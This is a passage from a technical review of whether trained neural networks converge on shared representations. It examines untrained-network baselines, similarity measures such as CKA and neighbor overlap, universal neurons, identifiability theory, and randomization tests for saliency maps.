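The same thing can happen in a network layer whose units have different average activations, and it happened more in the untrained networks. In NSD without normalization, the correlation between a network's dissimilarities and its overall response strengths was 0.564 for untrained networks and 0.205 for trained ones. But the two kinds of network predicted about equally well which photographs evoke strong responses in V1. The untrained networks scored higher because response strength dominated their dissimilarity tables, as it did the brain's.

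The next table gives the untrained networks' score at V1 minus the trained networks' score. All the RSA rows use correlation distance and leave the network's units as they are.

| Analysis | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, voxels not normalized | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| RSA, voxels normalized over all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| RSA, voxels normalized within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| RSA, voxels not normalized, response strength removed from both tables | +0.021 | −0.009 |
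| Ridge regression, 4 × 4 spatial grid | −0.043 | −0.054 |

The original analysis normalized the THINGS voxels over all sessions. But each person saw all 720 photographs in one session, so the average profile of that session remained in the data. In NSD, the photographs were spread over 30 sessions, and the same kind of normalization removed the profile. The profile doesn't affect regression, because a response common to all photographs only changes the constant bᵥ.

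The NSD result is the most convincing evidence for this explanation. Before downloading the unnormalized data, Leutenegger recorded the prediction that the advantage would appear without normalization, and it did in all eight people. Other parts of the explanation are less settled, and 24 of the 88 recorded predictions failed. In THINGS, an advantage of 0.021 remained after removing response strength, and the untrained networks also did better under another distance measure, which a shared profile can't affect. Leutenegger can't explain either result.

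Under regression, a baseline that used only luminance and local contrast predicted V1 better than every network tested, in both datasets. With a 4 × 4 grid in NSD, it scored 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the trained networks and 0.342 for the untrained ones. The networks were small and trained on small images, so the result may not hold for larger networks. Still, the trained networks' lead over the untrained ones at V1 is poor evidence that they learned features beyond brightness and contrast.

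### Early and higher areas

The evidence for early visual areas suggests that untrained convolutional networks can come close to trained ones, but it no longer gives good reason to think they are better. The V1 result of Cichy and colleagues may have the same cause as Leutenegger's, since they also compared patterns by correlation and don't report subtracting each voxel's average over the photographs. Repeating their analysis with that step would test this. Leutenegger also examined six larger architectures, and with NSD's standard normalization, the ImageNet-trained version of each scored higher at V1 than the untrained version.

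A match with V1 is also weak evidence of universality because most of the structure that people's V1 responses share can remain unexplained. By RSA, Leutenegger's small networks reached only 10 to 15 percent of the noise ceiling in NSD. Learned features may matter for the unexplained part.

In higher visual areas, training usually improves the match, and the improvement depends less on the analysis. Leutenegger's trained networks did better than the untrained ones in LOC, an object-selective area, by 0.011 in the original RSA and by 0.007 after standardizing the networks' units. In a similar area in NSD, the trained networks did better under regression in all eight people. The luminance-and-contrast baseline scored below both kinds of network there, so simple image properties can't explain the match in that area, although they can at V1.

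But learning can't explain all of a trained network's score in these areas either, because the untrained networks of Kazemian and colleagues reached about 70 percent of AlexNet's score. The benefit of training also depends on the network's design. Truzzi and Cusack's variant matched IT less well after training, but training still changed how its layers ranked against one another. In all three of their trained networks, the last layer matched IT significantly better than the first, while none of the random networks showed a significant difference.

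## How much agreement between trained networks exceeds the untrained baseline?

To measure this difference, researchers have to run the same analysis on trained and untrained networks, which few convergence studies do. It also helps to compare trained networks directly with untrained ones, because trained networks may share one set of features and untrained networks another. The average score within each group can't be used to detect this.

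### Fifty dimensions per vision model

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, made all of these comparisons. They took 162 vision models that differ in architecture, task and training data, and gave each one 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. From the activations in the next-to-last layer, they computed a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of photographs. They then approximated this table, S, as

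S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, and its entries measure how strongly each photograph belongs to it. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for a certain texture. Every model's dimensions are lists of values for the same photographs, so they can be compared directly even if the models' units have nothing in common.

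The score for two dimensions is their squared cosine similarity. Suppose one dimension has the value 1 for dogs and cats and 0 for everything else, while another has the value 1 for dogs only. If there are as many cats as dogs, the score is 0.5. For each pair of models, Mahner and colleagues chose the one-to-one pairing of dimensions with the highest total score, so no dimension could be matched with more than one other.

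Two unrelated dimensions get a positive score because their entries are never negative and the search picks the best pairing. To correct for this, Mahner and colleagues shuffled the photographs in one model 1,000 times and repeated the matching after each shuffle. They rescaled the real scores as Gröger and colleagues do for whole layers, using the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as the threshold. A dimension's universality is its average rescaled score across all the other models.

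Universality ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54 across the 8,100 dimensions. Repeating the approximation on a single model gives slightly different dimensions, which matched one another with a median score of 0.84, so a score of 1 isn't realistic. People who looked at the top photographs for a sample of dimensions found no common property in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions and 4 percent of the most universal ones. Most of the highly universal dimensions grouped photographs at least partly by what they showed, such as food or animals.

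### Untrained networks agree on different dimensions

In an appendix, Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis on randomly initialized versions of all 79 distinct architectures in their collection. They also tested random noise and a 50-number summary of each photograph's raw pixels.

| Comparison | Mean universality |
|---|---|
| Trained models with one another | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks with one another | 0.223 |
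| Untrained networks with trained models | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels with trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise with trained models | 0.030 |

The untrained baseline is the score of untrained networks compared with one another. It is 0.223, slightly higher than the trained average, so subtracting it would give learning a contribution of −0.027. The paper's main text mentions only that untrained networks score near the floor of the measure, which is true when they are compared with trained ones.

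The two averages cover different collections of networks, so they don't show that training made the networks less alike. The 162 models include 25 networks of a single design that learned different visual tasks, such as removing noise or estimating depth. Groups of these networks averaged only 0.05 to 0.12. If all 25 averaged 0.08, the other 137 models would average about 0.24 among themselves, a little above the average for the untrained networks. A fair test would compare trained and untrained versions of the same 79 architectures.

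Scores between untrained and trained networks are more informative about what the trained models share. After subtracting the noise score of 0.030, untrained networks score 0.017 against trained models, while trained models score 0.166 against one another, about ten times as high. If the trained models had only kept dimensions that random weights already provide, untrained networks would have scored much higher against them. The untrained dimensions' scores also have a standard deviation of only 0.029, so few of those dimensions can be good matches.

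Mahner and colleagues attribute the average noise score of 0.030 to the 5 percent of comparisons that pass the threshold by chance. Those comparisons would need a mean rescaled score of 0.6 to produce that average, which is implausible for chance matches, so something else probably contributes. This makes the small gap between 0.030 and 0.047 hard to interpret but barely affects the much larger gap between 0.047 and 0.196.

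The result also applies only to the next-to-last layer. Sharon and Dar found that a trained network's first layer can remain very similar to a random one, so untrained networks might match trained ones much better in that layer.

The trained models were also better at predicting recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.355 for trained models and 0.162 for untrained ones. Higher universality was associated with better predictions in trained models (r = 0.74), but untrained networks' agreement with one another had almost no relation to how well they predicted IT activity (r = 0.06).

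The results for human judgments were less clear. When people chose the odd one out of three pictures, trained models predicted their choices 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.2 percent for untrained networks and 33.3 percent for guessing. Networks that agreed more with others of their kind predicted the choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 among trained models and 0.67 among untrained ones. This link can therefore appear without learning, though one untrained network whose agreement with the others was near zero may have strengthened the untrained correlation.

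Training doesn't always produce dimensions that other models share. Mahner and colleagues separately compared four networks that differed only in their training images. The one trained only on faces had a universality of 0.056, barely above the 0.047 that untrained networks scored when compared with trained models. Those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Among the 25 networks trained on different tasks, universality was lowest for removing noise and highest for classifying objects.

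### Pictures and captions

Agreement between vision and language models should be harder to get from random weights. The two models receive different inputs and usually have different designs, so there are fewer explanations for agreement other than learning. Some agreement could still come from the inputs. An untrained vision model may place dark pictures close together, and an untrained language model may do the same with captions that contain the word "night".

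Huh and colleagues reported a score of 0.16 without comparing it to random models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) included random models in a similar comparison in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*. They measured neighbor overlap with k = 10 on 1,024 captioned pictures, where chance is about 0.01. They also used two other reference points, models trained on pictures and captions together and pairs of models that both process pictures or both process text.

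On COCO and DOCCI, two collections with informative captions, the overlap between separately trained vision models and text embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, exceeded 0.3. These pairs scored higher than the jointly trained CLIP (0.317 on COCO and 0.292 on DOCCI) but lower than Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer joint model (0.407 and 0.445). Pairs of models that process the same kind of input had an overlap of about 0.5.

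Herbst and colleagues plot the random models' scores but don't give the numbers or discuss them in the text. The written results therefore show that separately trained models can agree as well as some jointly trained ones, but not how far their agreement exceeds the untrained baseline.

The score of about 0.5 for models of the same kind needs its own untrained baseline. On pictures from Wikipedia, the overlap between trained vision models peaked at 0.538. *To Align or Not To Align* also reports an overlap of about 0.54 between untrained vision transformers from different families, on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. A score of 0.5 therefore can't be used to measure how similar two vision models become through learning. The comparison doesn't show that training adds nothing, because the two studies used different models and may have prepared the activations differently.

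Two other results from Herbst and colleagues suggest that the agreement between vision and language models is learned. First, it appears mainly in later layers, peaking in one comparison at layer 21 of a 24-layer vision model and layer 30 of the language model Qwen3-8B. Second, it was greater for more capable language models. Across 21 models on DOCCI, overlap correlated with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at r = 0.66, both before and after calibration against shuffled pairs. Untrained models have no such knowledge, but larger models tend to be more capable, so untrained versions of the 21 models would help to rule out an effect of size.

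The trend depends on the captions and the test. With short synthetic captions, the correlation between overlap and MMLU scores was only 0.26 and not statistically significant. Even on DOCCI, overlap did not correlate significantly with accuracy on school mathematics problems. The features the models learn to share seem to reflect knowledge about objects and scenes more than general ability.

### Latents in language models

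Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether SAE latents are arranged the same way in different language models. They paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then compared the directions of the paired latents, mainly with SVCCA. This measure reduces each set of directions to its main axes, finds weighted combinations of those axes that vary together across the pairs, and averages their correlations.

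SVCCA similarity between middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two models from the same family, was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the latents were paired at random. Random pairing is a permutation null, so this result doesn't show that the similarity required training.

Lan and colleagues also filtered the pairs. They removed latents that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, as well as cases in which several latents had the same partner. They kept a pair only if the two latents shared at least one of the five tokens that activated them most. Typically about 20 percent of the pairs remained. The shared-token filter favors latents tied to particular tokens, which SAEs also find in random transformers. However, the first layers, where single-token latents are usually most common, showed no significant similarity between models, which is evidence that the filter doesn't fully explain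 the similarity found elsewhere.

After Heap and colleagues published their results on random transformers, Lan and colleagues added their own baseline. They randomized everything except the word vectors in Pythia-70m, a small six-layer model, and trained SAEs on it. These SAEs had very low similarity to SAEs trained on the original model, and only 1 percent of the pairs passed the filters. Lan and colleagues concluded that their method detects structure in the model's computation, not just the sparsity of text.

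The baseline is too narrow to support that conclusion for the other models. Most of the SAEs in the main comparisons came from other groups, and those for Pythia were trained on about 8 billion tokens, while the SAEs in the baseline were trained on only 100 million. With these lower-quality SAEs, only 2 to 4 percent of pairs usually pass the filters even when both networks are trained, so the 1 percent for the randomized model is a smaller drop than it appears. Two such SAEs with different seeds had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 on matching layers of the same trained Pythia-70m.

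The baseline also compares a random model only with a trained one. This matters because, in the vision results, untrained networks scored 0.047 against trained models and 0.223 among themselves. Two randomized copies of Pythia-70m could be quite similar if both kept the trained word vectors. Residual connections would carry those vectors through the layers, so latents for the same token should point in similar directions in both copies. If each copy had its own random word vectors, latents for the same token would still be active in the same places, but their directions should be unrelated, so the SVCCA baseline would be close to the score for random pairing.

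### Units that recur across seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested the strictest version of universality, which requires single units to match. They used five GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed. They recorded the activity of every unit in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, over 100 million tokens. For each unit in one model, they found the most strongly correlated unit in each of the other four.

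To allow for matches that arise from searching so many candidates, they repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix. This replaces every unit with a random blend of the units in its layer. A unit's excess correlation is

(average best correlation with real units) − (average best correlation with blended units).

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units (1.3 percent) had an excess correlation above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues called these units universal, while noting that no threshold is correct in principle. The share was 4.16 percent in the smaller GPT-2 and 1.26 percent in Pythia-160m.

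This baseline blends the units of a trained layer, which keeps most of the layer's information, including anything the model learned. The comparison therefore tests whether the match depends on individual units, not whether training produced it. But an untrained baseline would probably be close to zero. Each unit in an untrained layer already applies a random blend of the layer's inputs, so blending the units again should make little difference to their best matches.

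The content of the universal units is stronger evidence of learning. Some respond to a particular letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. In an untrained model, each token has its own random vector, so nothing connects tokens that start with the same letter, and nothing would lead two untrained models to share such a unit. Another universal unit responds to medical text. The universal units also tend to be inactive most of the time and occasionally very active. For most of the other units, the weighted sums roughly follow a bell curve, as they would with random weights.

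Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed units of this kind through training, again in five small GPT-2 models and with randomly blended layers as the baseline. They counted 4.74 percent of units as universal after 100,000 training steps, 5.56 percent after 200,000 and 5.71 percent after 300,000. They concluded that universal units emerge early, but their first measurement came a quarter of the way through training, when the share was already 83 percent of its value at 300,000 steps. Measuring the same models at step 0 would have provided an untrained baseline and shown how much of the agreement developed during training.

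Nandan and colleagues also set the universal units' outputs to zero, which changed the models' predictions much more than zeroing all the other units did. If the result holds up, it would be good evidence that the universal units matter to what the models learned. It is surprising because the other units made up about 94 percent of the total, so the experiment is worth repeating.

### More agreement, or agreement about something new

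Trained networks don't clearly agree more than untrained ones when whole layers are compared on the same kind of input. In the vision study the averages were 0.196 and 0.223, and the language models of Usama and Chang shared more neighbors before training than after. Random weights should produce much less agreement when the comparison is between single units or between pictures and captions. A modest score would therefore be better evidence of learning in these comparisons than in the others, but the studies don't report the untrained scores as numbers.

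Trained vision models consistently differ a lot from untrained ones in direct comparisons. Untrained networks had a universality of 0.047 when compared with trained models, and in *To Align or Not To Align*, pretrained vision models shared few neighbors with random versions. Most of what trained vision models have in common in these layers therefore arose during training, even if they have no more in common than they did before it.

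It is less clear what the untrained networks' shared dimensions represent. Mahner and colleagues compared the raw pixels only with trained models, and the people who labeled dimensions worked from the main collection, which included only one untrained network. Comparing the untrained networks' shared dimensions with the pixels would show whether they capture only simple properties such as brightness. Having people label them would show whether any group photographs by kind of object, as the trained models' most universal dimensions do.

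## Can the comparison separate architecture from learning?

Researchers often use an untrained baseline to work out how much of the agreement between trained networks comes from architecture and how much from learning. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one can give a negative value for learning, which makes no sense as a share of the agreement. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, the mean CKA was 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between untrained ones, so learning's contribution would be 0.612 − 0.864 = −0.252.

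### Why subtraction fails

Subtracting the agreement between untrained networks from the agreement between trained ones isolates the effect of learning only if training keeps the initial agreement and adds to it. But training can also remove some of that agreement, because it changes the weights that produced it. Simon and colleagues describe training as the joint effect of architecture, data, task and learning rule, which interact nonlinearly.

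CKA is a cosine similarity, so each kernel can be treated as a vector of length 1. Suppose every trained kernel has a shared part with weight √0.612 and a private part with weight √0.388, and all these parts are orthogonal. The CKA between two trained networks is then 0.612. Suppose also that the untrained kernels have a shared part with weight √0.864, which gives the untrained score of 0.864.

Training could have produced these scores in two opposite ways. It may have replaced all the structure the untrained networks shared with new shared structure, in which case the trained networks learned everything they have in common. Or it may have kept some of the original shared structure and added only structure unique to each network, in which case they learned none of what they have in common. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained score gives −0.252 in both cases, but the CKA between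 a trained and an untrained network would be 0 in the first case and √(0.612 × 0.864) = 0.73 in the second.

In this simplified model, if the trained-to-untrained CKA is t, the inherited part of the agreement is t²/0.864. If t were 0.5, the inherited part would be 0.29 and the new part 0.32. Real kernels don't divide this neatly, so the estimate would be rough. Usama and Chang call the agreement that remains after training a residue of shared architecture and shared data statistics, but their two averages can't establish that.

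A positive difference has the same problem. If trained networks score 0.60 and untrained ones 0.50, the learned agreement could be anything from 0, if training only strengthened a pattern that both networks started with, to 0.60, if training replaced that pattern completely. Direct comparisons between trained and untrained networks, like those of Mahner and colleagues, narrow this range.

### Bias that acts only through training

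Even a perfect division between structure present before training and structure added by training wouldn't separate architecture from learning, because the architecture also influences what a network learns. In the deep image prior, for example, the network fits photographs more easily than noise, and this tendency appears only when researchers start adjusting the weights.

The optimization method is a clearer case, since it has no effect before training. Sharon and Dar found that in convolutional networks trained with Adam, first layers resembled random ones late in training. The effect didn't appear in vision transformers or with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They found that it required Adam's rescaling of the gradient for each weight, which SGD doesn't do. A network has the same untrained baseline whichever method later trains it, so a comparison with that baseline counts any effect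 of the method as learning.

*Representation Biases* (2026) reviews evidence that networks represent some features more strongly than others, depending on how complex the features are and how often they occur in the data. This bias appears in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, and generally persists under different optimization methods. For example, linear features tend to dominate the representations of large language models, although the models also represent many nonlinear features weakly. CKA gives the most weight to directions with high variance, so two networks could score high by emphasizing the same easy features. Comparing different architectures wouldn't remove this source of agreement.

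Other biases are specific to a design. In *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks, vision transformers and Fourier neural operators from scratch on biological images. The design affected the spatial scale of the features the networks learned. If two convolutional networks develop the same bias toward features of a certain size only during training, the untrained baseline won't include it.

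The untrained baseline can also overstate the role of architecture. People chose convolution, ReLUs and residual connections largely because networks with these components worked well on real data. A design selected through many rounds of such testing carries some information about photographs or text before anyone trains its weights. The random-weight networks that an evolutionary search selected for their match to brain data are an extreme example. Agreement between two untrained networks may therefore partly reflect what their designers learned from data. Such agreement would fit a broad claim of convergence on a shared reality, in which the world's structure makes some ways of processing images of it work better than others, but it isn't evidence for Huh and colleagues' explanations.

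### A feature can be real without being learned

An untrained network may contain a feature because the inputs contain it. In a random transformer, for example, an SAE latent for "trainers" responds to a word in the text. If a feature is as common in untrained networks as in trained ones, that counts against the claim that networks converged on it through learning. The feature may still be a real property of the inputs, and a trained network may still use a feature that was present before training.

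A learned feature may reflect the training data more than the world. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether four language models group related concepts. Three reliably grouped concepts from the same topic, but only Mistral reliably grouped true synonyms with different wording. The paper suggests that the models' agreement comes largely from which words occur together in their shared training data. Untrained networks have no information about which words occur together, so a comparison with them would show that this agreement is learned. But it would support the Platonic hypothesis less than agreement about what the words mean would.

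### When theory predicts convergence

The strongest theoretical case for learned convergence comes from identifiability theory, the study of when a training objective determines the representation a network should learn. If the objective has only one best representation, apart from simple changes such as rotation, then all networks that reach it must match, whatever their seeds and even if they already matched before training.

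Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a result of this kind for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns from pairs of related inputs, such as two photographs of one scene. Training adjusts its encoder f to minimize

E[ℓ(f(x), f(x′))] + Ω(f),

where x and x′ are a training pair, ℓ measures how far apart their representations are, and E is the average over pairs. The term Ω stops the encoder from giving every input the same representation.

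The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states. An image encoder receives a picture of each state and a text encoder receives a caption, and no two states produce the same picture or the same caption. If the two encoders train on pairs that connect the same states equally often, their training problems are identical except for how the states are represented in the input. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation or reflection, the encoders' best representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

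Suppose the world has two beach scenes and two street scenes, all equally common. Nine in ten training pairs connect scenes of the same kind, including a scene with itself, and the rest connect a beach with a street. Each encoder outputs one number per scene, with mean 0 and variance 1 over the four scenes. The average squared distance between paired outputs is smallest when both beaches get 1 and both streets get −1, or the reverse. Only the mixed pairs then differ, so the average is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. Image and text encoders that reach this optimum will agree, except possibly in sign.

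If each encoder outputs two numbers, the second can separate the two beaches or the two streets equally well. The image encoder might separate the beaches and the text encoder the streets, so their second numbers would be unrelated even though both encoders are at the optimum. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for a squared-distance objective, but only when the last dimension the encoder keeps is strictly better than the next best one. In the example, only the first number meets this condition.

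The theorem assumes that the encoder can compute the best function and that training finds it with unlimited data, so architecture doesn't appear in it. Real captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, and image and text encoders rarely train on matching pairs. A second theorem covers mismatched pairs and bounds how far the two representations can differ. The bound is tighter when the pairs are more alike and the gap is larger.

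The guarantee is weaker for ordinary language models. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction determines a model's representation at best up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch one direction tenfold, which changes distances, nearest neighbors and CKA. Two ideal language models could therefore contain the same information and still score low on the measures that Huh and colleagues and others use.

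Balestriero and LeCun compared an image encoder with text encoders on 1,000 photographs and their captions, using neighbor overlap with k = 10. An untrained text encoder scored 0.010, the chance level, while trained ones scored 0.042 to 0.062. When they compared image and text encoders at matching stages of training, every pair started at chance. Subtracting the untrained score is harmless here because there is no initial agreement for training to overwrite. The trained scores are low, but they are good evidence that the encoders learned what little they share.

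The training objective also made a large difference. Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders of the same size on the same texts, then compared them with the vision model DINOv2 on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The overlap was 0.184 when the training pairs were different descriptions of one image, 0.111 with next-token prediction, and 0.088 when the pairs were two corrupted copies of one text. The 0.184 figure is somewhat favorable, because an extra run with a different setting reached only 0.121. An image-captioning model wrote most of the texts, so they may reflect how a vision model represents pictures. That alone can't explain the differences between the objectives, because all three used the same texts.

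*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for models of different languages. It uses artificial languages that share the upper rules of a grammar but differ in the lower ones. An algorithm called belief propagation predicts the next token in these languages as well as possible. The similarities it predicts between languages roughly match those measured in small transformers trained on the languages and in pretrained language models. Belief propagation has no trained weights, so the similarities it predicts must come from structure the languages share.

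### Networks that share an ending but not a history

Theorems about the best solution may not describe where training ends. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small convolutional networks on handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence.

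Mutlu measured the remaining difference as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached nearly the same accuracy, but their representations still differed by 0.139 on average. After five pairs continued to 50,000 shared training steps, their accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points and their representations by 0.190. That is an average CKA of 0.81, so the networks still had a lot in common. To judge how much of the difference comes from the order of the tasks, we would also need the score for networks that learned the tasks in the same order but saw the examples in a different sequence.

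In the 20 main pairs, linear probes trained on plenty of labeled examples classified the digits about equally well from both networks. We would expect this if the representations differed mainly by a linear map, as identifiability theory allows for some objectives, but equal accuracy doesn't prove that they do.

### Studies that vary data, task and architecture

A more direct way to find out why networks agree is to change one possible cause at a time. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Vu and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied how much two networks' training data or tasks overlapped. To change the task without changing the data, they made images that each contained a colored shape and a digit. When the tasks overlapped least, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. When they overlapped most, both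 networks learned to name the shape, digit and color together.

CKA generally rose with both data overlap and task overlap. Li, Vu and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. It was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for task, and 0.747 when both changed together. These figures don't measure how much each cause raises CKA, and they come from different sets of images and models. In the task experiment, the least similar networks had 8 and 10 classes to learn, while the most similar had 800 each, so some of the increase in CKA may come from learning finer distinctions.

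Studies of existing models cover more designs but control fewer of the differences between them. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image collections. They computed CKA for every pair of models on each collection, then tested whether the pairs most alike on one collection were also most alike on another. The correlation averaged 0.756, depended mainly on the training objective, and was highest for models trained without labels or captions. Models also clustered by objective, but not obviously by architecture or size.

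Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, concluded that architecture family is the main predictor of similarity. Using CKA and a second measure, they found that transformers resembled one another more than they resembled convolutional networks. Some of the transformers had learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone, so a shared objective can't fully explain their similarity. But the convolutional group contained only two related designs, and it included untrained networks and networks trained on small images. The comparison between families therefore doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of training. LLaVA's image encoder, one of the transformers, also comes from CLIP, another model in the comparison, so the two aren't independent.

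Ciernik and colleagues' collection of models has a different imbalance. Only models trained on pictures with captions used the largest datasets, and every model trained on one large labeled dataset learned from labels. Some of the effect they attribute to the objective may therefore come from the data. How much a cause appears to matter also depends on how much it varies among the models. If every model in a study had been trained on ImageNet, for example, training data couldn't explain any differences between them, however strongly it affects representations.

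The ranking of causes also depends on the measure. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, CKA was higher among three models that read text from left to right than between any of them and an encoder that reads in both directions. Neighbor overlap didn't separate the two designs. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models of the human visual system?* compared 72 networks with activity in 16 regions of the human visual system. Even large differences in architecture mattered little, while the training task had clear effects. The study used fitted regression, which may hide differences that CKA would detect.

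In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found individual dimensions that recur across vision networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Keeping only a network's most universal dimensions, fewer than ten of them, hardly changed its similarity to the brain. A single architecture can't explain dimensions that appear in so many designs, but biases common to all the networks could, including a preference for features that are easy to learn.

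The effect of architecture also changes during training. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, by Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, compared more than 600 models with eight sets of brain recordings. According to the project's page at EPFL, architectures differed sharply in how well they matched the brain after a little training, but the differences shrank as training data and computing power increased. A study of briefly trained networks could therefore find a large effect of architecture that would nearly disappear if the same designs were trained much longer.

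## Which controls should a convergence study report?

Untrained networks can reveal agreement that doesn't come from learning, but only if researchers choose the right kind of untrained network and interpret the scores correctly. Research on saliency maps has used random weights as a control since 2018, and it shows how either step can go wrong.

### A randomization test for saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered for a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map can't explain what a network learned if it looks the same after what the network learned is erased. They randomized the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, from the output down to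 the input, and computed new maps after each step. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact.

Gradient maps and maps from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at the ReLUs, produced nearly the same maps even when all the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly permuted labels until they had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although these networks did no better than chance on new images.

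The maps that survived looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no network. A simple network with one 3 × 3 convolutional filter, a ReLU and a final sum suggests why. Its gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. The same ReLUs are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there and changes only at edges. The map therefore outlines the objects in a photograph whether or not the network can recognize them.

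### Objections and replies

The first objection concerned the similarity measure. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) responded to an earlier paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. It examined integrated gradients, a method that multiplies an averaged gradient by each pixel's difference from a black image. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black, so the method gives them a value of zero for any network. Shared zeros raise a rank correlation. For example, two lists of random positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 after half the entries in each are replaced with zeros in the same places.

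The earlier paper had also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the class. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still ignored the signs, the correlation between the original and randomized maps fell to about 0.4. Chance would give about the same value, since multiplying the same digit by two sets of random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.424. When they restored the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

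In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues therefore reported correlations with and without signs. The signed correlation for integrated gradients dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers, yet a bird in the photograph was still visible in the maps. They took this as a warning against judging maps by eye and did not change their conclusion about guided backpropagation.

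Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, also challenged that verdict. When a picture contains only a digit, saliency maps for a trained and a random network can both reasonably highlight it. They therefore designed tasks in which only part of the picture mattered. In one, each image combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but they doubt that the test can tell good methods from bad ones, since both methods they tried passed on the new tasks.

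Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise score close to the best possible on the randomization test, because they never resemble one another. A faithful map should change only as much as the network does, and randomizing the upper layers can leave much of a network's behavior in place. When they randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones, because residual connections carried much of the signal past the random layer.

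Strong activations in the intact lower layers also tend to dominate in the layers that follow. Suppose two equally large groups of activations feed into a unit with random weights, and one group is at least ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the weak group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3 percent of the time. They recommend using the test only to establish whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods that pass. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes for the test. One is to average over noisy samples, and the other is a version that no longer depends on a similarity score between maps.

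Convergence studies face the same problems. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation much as the kernel's diagonal inflates ordinary CKA. A low score between trained and untrained networks may only mean that one of the representations is noisy. It is evidence of learning only if the trained networks also agree with one another. A network with a few randomized layers still retains much of what it learned.

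### What each control removes

Morcos and Leavitt argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability studies too often lack a concrete null hypothesis, a statement of what researchers would see if the claim were false. Each control in the table corresponds to a different null hypothesis.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
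| Raw inputs or simple statistics, such as brightness | Similarity among the inputs | The network | Do the networks share more than the inputs' surface structure? |
| Permuted pairings | Each network's own representation | The match between inputs | Are the representations related at all? |
| Weights at initialization | Architecture, starting scheme, inputs | All training | Did the agreement arise in training? |
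| Re-randomized weights | Mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | The arrangement of the weights and their exact values | Does agreement need more than the trained weights' average and spread? |
| Shuffled trained weights | Every trained value, including extreme ones | The position of each value | Does the arrangement of the weights matter? |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | Learned word vectors | What the later layers learned | Did the later layers add anything? |
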